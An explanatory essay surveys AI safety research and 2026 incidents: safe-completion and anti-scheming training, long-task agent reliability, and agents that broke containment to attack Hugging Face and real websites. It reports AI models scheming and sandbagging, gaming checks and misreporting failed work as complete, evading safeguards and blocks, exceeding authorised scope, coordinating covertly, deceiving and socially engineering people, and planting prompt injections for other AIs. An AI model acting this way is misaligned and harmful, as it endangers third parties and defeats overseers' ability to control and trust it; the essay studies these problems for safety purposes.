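The early rules mostly specified when a model should refuse, which made its behaviour depend on how a user phrased a request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3 for the electrical details of igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

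OpenAI's replacement, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It keeps the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each from 0 to 1. Suppose detailed instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while general safety guidance might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer.

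In a controlled comparison on a model like o4-mini, safe completion made answers to dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes) safer than refusal training did. Human reviewers found its answers more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%, with similar safety. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 Thinking this way, and its mistakes were less serious than o3's. Among unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

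*DUAL-Bench* (2025), an outside test of models on images and text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, at an average of only 7.9%. Most models still either complied or refused. OpenAI's better results came from testing requests from ChatGPT users, so the method may not carry over well to images.

By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra was significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks, and more resistant to prompt injection. Astra also responded more safely to unsafe requests and refused fewer harmless ones. It can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high-risk. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal has kept improving, but Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

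### Replications on open models

Researchers outside OpenAI have copied the method by training one model on another's outputs. *STAR-1* (2025) combined safety policies from several AI companies into rules for eight categories of harm. The researchers gave 41,000 requests and the matching rules to DeepSeek-R1 and selected 1,000 of the resulting examples for training.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used the larger set with seven teacher models and six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general abilities. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48% to 57% of its performance on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Much of that loss probably came from imitating a weak reasoner, not from learning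 safety rules. OpenAI avoids this problem by having a strong model generate its own examples.

The students also kept some unsafe behaviour from before the safety training. When a student gave a harmful answer, sampling the same prompt eight times often produced mostly safe ones. The harmful answers tended to have activations closer to those of the original model, as though the training had not affected them. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and chose the one whose activations were least like the original model's. This cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but also lowered performance by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The safety improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

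### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried the method on a harder problem than chat requests. Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while pretending to be aligned. Since current models rarely have coherent long-term goals, the researchers measured covert actions instead, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a short version of the rules they taught:

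- **AS1:** Take no covert actions and do not deceive strategically.
- **AS2:** Treat any pressure to break AS1 as a violation of core policy.
- **AS3:** Report violations of AS1.
- **AS4:** When unsure whether something breaks these rules, assume that it does.
- **AS5:** If it is impossible to follow the rules, refuse and say so.
- **GP1 to GP4:** Share reasoning and intentions with people, ask them about unclear principles, follow the rules in unfamiliar situations, and accept no excuse for breaking them, such as the greater good.

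The researchers started from the released versions of o3 and o4-mini. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, by Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025), describes training tasks with a rule that the model had to break secretly to succeed. The right response was to refuse and tell someone. Nearly identical tasks had an honest solution, so the model could not earn full reward by always refusing. The fine-tuning examples had both good reasoning and good actions, but reinforcement learning rewarded only the actions.

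The tests were deliberately different from the training. Other researchers built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, covering sabotage, sandbagging, reward hacking and other misconduct. In one, o3 had to grade a transcript of its own sandbagging. Before the new training, it identified the sandbagging, reasoned that nobody was monitoring its chain of thought, and reported that it had not sandbagged.

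| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in chats resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The covert-action rates are conservative. Hobbhahn says about six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind flagged cases and counted only those where the model clearly meant to deceive. A looser standard would roughly double the rates. The chat test showed a fall of about half, which is much smaller than the thirtyfold reduction. The two results are not directly comparable because the methods differed, but the chat result is closer to what users would experience.

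One possible reason for the gap is that the models learned to recognise tests. After the training, both models said in about 5% of cases that someone might be testing their alignment or honesty, roughly double the earlier rate for o3. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such thoughts from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* therefore suggests that the improvement may partly be "test behavior".

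O3's stated suspicion that it was being tested probably cannot explain the whole improvement. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of the 5% of cases where it mentioned a test, its rate of covert actions would have been at most about 5.4%, still well below 13%. Hobbhahn also thinks it very unlikely that suspicion accounts for the entire effect. The increase in stated suspicion was much smaller than the one OpenAI saw in its reinforcement learning run without safety training.

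A model might also suspect a test without writing it down. *Training Natural Schemers* (October 2026) still calls awareness of testing a confounder in evaluations of scheming. In that study, a model whose behaviour depended on oversight mentioned being tested in at most 1% of episodes on an outside benchmark, compared with 6% to 23% for other models. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves the same way when it is not being watched.

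### Values or citations

When OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, one of the company's co-founders said the method "may apply to AGI and beyond", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*. Critics doubted that a model that reasons about rules necessarily cares about their purpose.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi praises the method as a way to stop an already aligned model from making mistakes within a fixed set of rules. But if the model has bad aims, reasoning more carefully might only help it pursue them. The blogger also worries that using AI judgement to train AI could entrench any mistakes in the starting model or the rules. A commenter asks what a model should do when an action has a small chance of breaking a rule, or when every option breaks one. AS4 addresses the first case by having the model assume the worst.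 This is sensible when refusing does little harm, but less so in another commenter's example, where an operator must exceed a machine's stated limits to prevent a disaster.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares a model's reasoning about safety rules to a graded school essay on how a pupil did the homework. Pupils who had used Wikipedia wrote that they had done careful research, and a smarter model might similarly learn to write whatever reflections its trainers want. According to the post, this is less of a danger for models that need their chain of thought to reach a good answer. But models have since become much better at answering without one, which makes the objection stronger.

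In the anti-scheming study, the trained models usually cited the right rule and then followed it, even in situations unlike those in training, so they had learned more than a set of stock answers. But Hobbhahn also found rare cases where a model ignored the rules, or cited the rule against lying and then lied. Very occasionally, a model made up a rule, claiming that AS1 required it to lie.

Pachocki makes a related distinction between goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do what people ask, and value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. He writes that rewarding a model for following a specification can work very well on average, but that it depends heavily on which situations the training oversight covers and how well the model generalises from them. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents respected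 a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

The main alternative is to build on good behaviour that a model learned from its pretraining data. According to Pachocki, this can fail under further optimisation, because a model rewarded for achieving very hard goals may learn to adapt principled-sounding thoughts to fit those goals. Hobbhahn saw signs of this in o3 before the anti-scheming training. The model seemed to have learned that it should not lie, but it was also trying to finish the task, and it sometimes reasoned that the case was an exception.

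## Safety research on long-running coding agents

A model that applies its safety rules well in one conversation may still break them somewhere in a day's work. A long-horizon agent works through many steps with tools, over what would take a person hours or days, and every step is another chance to go wrong. If each step carries a probability *p* of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* steps is

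1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.1%, that is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

Steps are usually not independent, because an agent's earlier choices affect its later steps. Suppose an agent goes wrong early in one run out of 100 and then breaks a rule on 10% of that run's steps, but never breaks one in the other 99 runs. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of 1,000-step runs contain a violation, and those contain about 100 each. The rate can also rise during a task. If it is 0.1% for the first 800 steps and 1% for the last 200, after the agent gets stuck, the chance of at least one violation is about 94%. The average rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in a long task.

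When the only reward comes from tests at the end of a task, basic GRPO reinforces every step of a passing attempt, including harmful steps that the tests don't check. No one reads the full record of a long task, so people rely on automated monitors and the agent's own final report.

### Measuring how long a task an agent can do

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of agents' ability on long tasks. It expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs, which is different from how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each agent six times per task, then fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

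P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR introduced the horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to a blog post about the paper, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, the horizon had doubled about every seven months, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

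The 2026 models soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In January, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would take on them. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty, as METR's widely differing figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

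METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

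Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

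METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score them. The human completion times are for people new to the project. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's own research without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company figures with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to refute METR's trend, but it is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of dependable work.

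For safety, the larger gap is between 50% success and the reliability people need from an agent with access to important systems. METR does not report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Rare misconduct is even harder to measure. METR uses about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model. If an agent broke a serious rule in 0.1% of runs, there would be a 37% chance that 1,000 runs contained no violations. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

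### Agents that build on their own code

Most coding benchmarks grade one task once, so they don't test how an agent handles the consequences of its earlier decisions. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a November paper from the company Klavis AI, chains 5 to 15 requests on the same code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter (a program that runs code) for version 5.1 of the language Lua, then updates it release by release to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left at the end of the previous one. A hidden verifier checks whether the code meets the new requirements and, in most tasks, whether earlier features still work.

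Nine models attempted 69 tasks four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 did best but completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 tasks were never completed by any model. Agents also do worse as work accumulates on other benchmarks where each change depends on earlier ones.

Step outcomes were far from independent. Across all models, a step passed 70.2% of the time when the previous step had passed and 14.1% when it had failed. Opus passed 56.8% of its steps. If these had been independent, it would have completed only about 6% of the shortest tasks (0.568⁵) and 1% of tasks of the median length, eight steps. Its actual completion rate was much higher because successes clustered. Some of this clustering must come from differences in difficulty between tasks, and some from agents building on broken code. Zeng and colleagues have not yet separated the two, which would require starting later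 steps from a correct solution.

Running out of time explains few of the failures. In a sample of final reports, agents described 52% of failed steps as complete and named no problem. The last column of this table shows how often the verifier still failed a step when the agent had given it such a clean report:

| Model | Tasks solved | Steps failed | Failed despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
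| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 8.7% | 65% | 57% |

When Grok's final report mentions no problems, that is almost no evidence that the work is sound, and such reports from Opus are wrong about a quarter of the time. Many of the false reports were probably honest mistakes, though a user who reads only the final report can't tell these from lies. Agents often tested their work against their own reading of the specification, so the tests passed even when that reading was wrong. In other cases the agents had evidence of the error. For example, a Qwen agent reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written itself, even though this violated the standard in its workspace.

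The benchmark mainly measures competence, but its results also include a case of an agent exceeding its instructions. GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid it.

### Replaying real coding work

Benchmarks don't show how an agent behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI tried to predict this for Astra by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final turn, which could include many tool calls. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 is conduct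 that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan.

Astra received 34 level 3 flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). A split this uneven would be very unlikely if both models had the same underlying rate. Neither received a level 4 flag. Milder flags fell from 19.46% with Sol to 13.62% with Astra, though Astra searched for credentials more often. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages as that service. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live.

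Halving a small per-turn rate of serious flags makes less relative difference as tasks get longer. If an agent took 1,000 such turns independently, the chance of at least one serious flag would be about 74% for Sol and 47% for Astra.

The replay was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model mentioned one made Astra's advantage slightly larger, so stated suspicion does not explain that advantage.

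The monitor used the chain of thought to detect misconduct, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misconduct. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting data, but a smaller drop in detection could account for part of the improvement.

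The replay also covers only the last turn. The earlier turns came from the original conversation, often with a different model, so Astra never had to continue from its own earlier mistakes. The method samples many moments from long tasks without observing Astra over a whole task.

### Keeping to restrictions and scope

Another way to study long tasks is to start an agent at the point where it is most likely to misbehave. OpenAI built several such tests. In one, a safety reviewer in Codex has just blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. In another, the agent meets a barrier in its environment, such as a denied access request. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra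 cannot have learned these particular cases.

A third test used very difficult hacking problems, with a second copy of the answer planted in a system the agent had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

Results from UK AISI, which OpenAI published alongside its own, were less reassuring. The institute simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to open-source projects. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. In a subset of runs prone to such attacks, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, so forgetting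 the scope cannot be the main explanation. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it is unclear how much this affected its actions.

Tests with few runs can easily miss rare failures. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

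None of these tests varies how much work the agent has already done, so they do not show whether agents follow an instruction less reliably as the context fills with code, error messages and their own notes. *Multi-step SWE* comes closer, finding that the share of steps passed falls from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last. But that decline combines the effects of lapses in attention, broken code and harder requests.

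### Rewarding each step by approval

Training can also make long tasks riskier by rewarding plans that work for reasons no overseer understands. *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to prevent this. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, however late they come. MONA gives each step the reward

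*r* = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later results do not flow back to earlier steps. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The program might have a 60% chance of passing thorough tests and a 100% chance of passing trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step when the program later passes, so it favours trivial tests. MONA instead rewards that step using an overseer's rating, which might be 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. A later pass does not change this reward, so training favours thorough tests.

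One of the paper's experiments used this two-step task with a language model. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests, while training with MONA did not. A second experiment examined whether a model would pass hidden information from one step to the next. A third used a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera that was supposed to limit how much reward it collected. In each case MONA prevented a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced, without anyone having to detect the hack. All three settings are much smaller than a day of software engineering.

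The same restriction can also reduce performance. An agent trained with MONA does not learn a good plan from its success if the overseer cannot see why the early steps are useful. It may also collect less measured reward, though some of the lost reward would have come from hacking. The performance loss should be small when experts can judge a step in advance, but large when the best step looks strange until it works, which could easily be true of an early design decision in a 15-step coding task.

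MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing tests that look thorough but are not. The paper argues that these are easier to deal with, which is plausible as long as each step is small enough to judge. On a task with 1,000 steps, however, a person or an automated system would have to judge every step. Treating an hour of work as one step would reduce the number of judgements, but would let the agent learn hacks that take up to an hour to carry out.

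### From short tests to long tasks

Short tests can support comparisons between models. Astra kept to restrictions better than Sol in all three of OpenAI's tests and received fewer serious flags in the replay, so it probably behaves better over long tasks too. How often it will misbehave in a long task is much harder to infer, because that also depends on how often the task gives it a reason to. In the test of whether agents get around barriers, Astra's rate of 19% was a large improvement on Sol's 64%. But an agent with an independent 19% chance of getting around each barrier has a 65% chance of getting around at least one of five. At Sol's rate, the chance is over 99%. The barriers in that test were mostly low-stakes, and outside safeguards would stop many of the attempts.

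Researchers could also use the experiment that Zeng and colleagues plan for competence to study conduct. They could place the same restriction at the second and twelfth steps, and run the twelfth step starting from the agent's own work and again from a clean copy. Comparing the results would show whether an agent's conduct gets worse because the task is long, because its own earlier mistakes have left it stuck, or not at all.

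## Computer-use agents and the incidents of 2026

A computer-use agent operates the same programs and websites that people do. Software sends the model a screenshot or the text of a web page. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a click at a given position, typed text or a command. The software carries out the action and sends back the new screen. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or runs out of steps. The user's request and the screen contents reach the model as tokens in the same context, so the model has to learn in training to obey the request and treat the screen contents as information.

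Researchers mainly study three risks. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. The agent can also take destructive or unauthorised actions without being asked, such as deleting files or buying something. Finally, a user can ask for help with a crime, and the agent may be able to commit it as well as explain how.

OS-Harm (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that covers all three risks, with 50 tasks for each. The agent uses desktop programs, including an email client, a browser and a code editor. A language model judges whether the agent completed the task and whether it acted safely. Measured against human reviewers' judgments, the judge's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.76 for completion and 0.79 for safety. The models tested, which included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, complied with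 many harmful requests, were fairly vulnerable to planted instructions and occasionally did something unsafe unprompted. The benchmark probably understates the risk from planted instructions, because their wording was fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep rewording them until they worked.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. In realistic browsing and office environments, Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take excessive access or get around controls. It also responded more safely to requests for help with fraud or planning violence. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the comparison with Sol does not show how often Astra still fails.

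Training can also teach an agent to exceed its authority. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and give it a particular update time, which the site offered no way to set. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and earned reward for using them to change the time directly.

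### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each task gave an agent a program with a particular vulnerability that the agent had to exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out safeguards that it uses in its products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but let them install software from an internal package server.

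OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents began leaving notes, and by late May some were using the server to reach the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Responders linked it to the ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

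METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack, which used login credentials exposed on the public internet and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke further into OpenAI's research systems before a security alert on 19 July led staff to uncover the activity.

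The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Soon after setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. By the model's classification, 97 wanted the grader's code, information about it or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents, with many having several motives.

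Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which is hard to explain as simple pursuit of their own reward. But many of these agents believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag.

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Over 90% of those already active on the board joined anyway. A few declined, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

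Messages from other agents could have much the same effect as a prompt injection. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

METR's account has important limits. Two of its staff and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators, so the counts of motives are rough. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

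OpenAI studied training by running monitors over old chains of thought. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed their surroundings, and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they legitimately worked in teams.

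Impossible tasks seem to have mattered too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents with more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the board. This could be because they were more persistent or because they had more time to find it.

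### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in hacking tests run with an outside partner, Irregular. In these tests, Claude had to find a hidden flag in a fictional scenario. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the environment was in fact connected to the internet, so Claude could get online without breaking out of it.

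Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
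- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later realised that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic initially judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly treated real systems as part of a simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company conceded in September that its earlier claims about Claude's beliefs had rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". Researchers who study faithfulness had warned for years against relying on models' own accounts in this way. The new diagnosis also used repeated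 sampling from the transcripts and analysis of the models' activations.

The original search also missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the misconduct in UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In late July, the institute ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute's counts imply that this happened in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and these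 figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also attempted prompt injection by planting instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and follow them.

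AISI concluded that the agent did these things to complete its task. Faulty prompts in some runs made it seem that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people. However, the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. The institute's earlier cheating study had found agents attacking systems outside a test, but AISI had not previously seen agents use social engineering on real people.

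In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four more kinds of misconduct by Claude, this time including cases from the company's own everyday use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

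IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic rated all these cases as much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents, with minimal real-world impact. Two of the four categories involve getting around a limit to reach information, which resembles what Sol and Astra did in OpenAI's tests of barriers.

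### New rules for tests and training

The first changes tightened isolation. OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment where the agents had run and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation. It also asked them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision. UK AISI staff must now justify internet access, which was previously granted by default. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases.

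Both companies also paused some work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also restricted access to the main model involved in the attack. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of pre-release models, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

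OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests in the Hugging Face incident. The company now requires them for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. During training, Anthropic uses a modified version to avoid teaching models to evade the classifier.

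OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation that Astra-class models must pass before employees can use them. Passing such a test can support a safety case, but only for the kinds of behaviour it covers.

Some of the new rules concern how testers write tasks. Anthropic wants testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable and to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the model does have internet access, the instruction still applies, but the false claim gives the model a reason to think everything it finds is simulated. OpenAI is expanding rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is sensible, given the evidence from ImpossibleBench that giving models an honest way out can reduce cheating. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorised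 instructions, including those from other agents.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, including whether reinforcement learning encouraged the behaviour. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its hacking incidents for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. That should allow a deeper inquiry than METR's six days at OpenAI.

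### Poor containment or bad training

The case for blaming containment is strongest for Anthropic's hacking incidents, where the models had open internet access and the prompt gave them false information. OpenAI has evidence for this explanation too. Giving models ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

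That second claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and staff let the test continue after a security tool flagged the agents on 27 June. This complicates Potts's argument that monitoring the infrastructure would have made chain-of-thought monitoring redundant, since responders might have seen from the agents' reasoning why the activity was serious.

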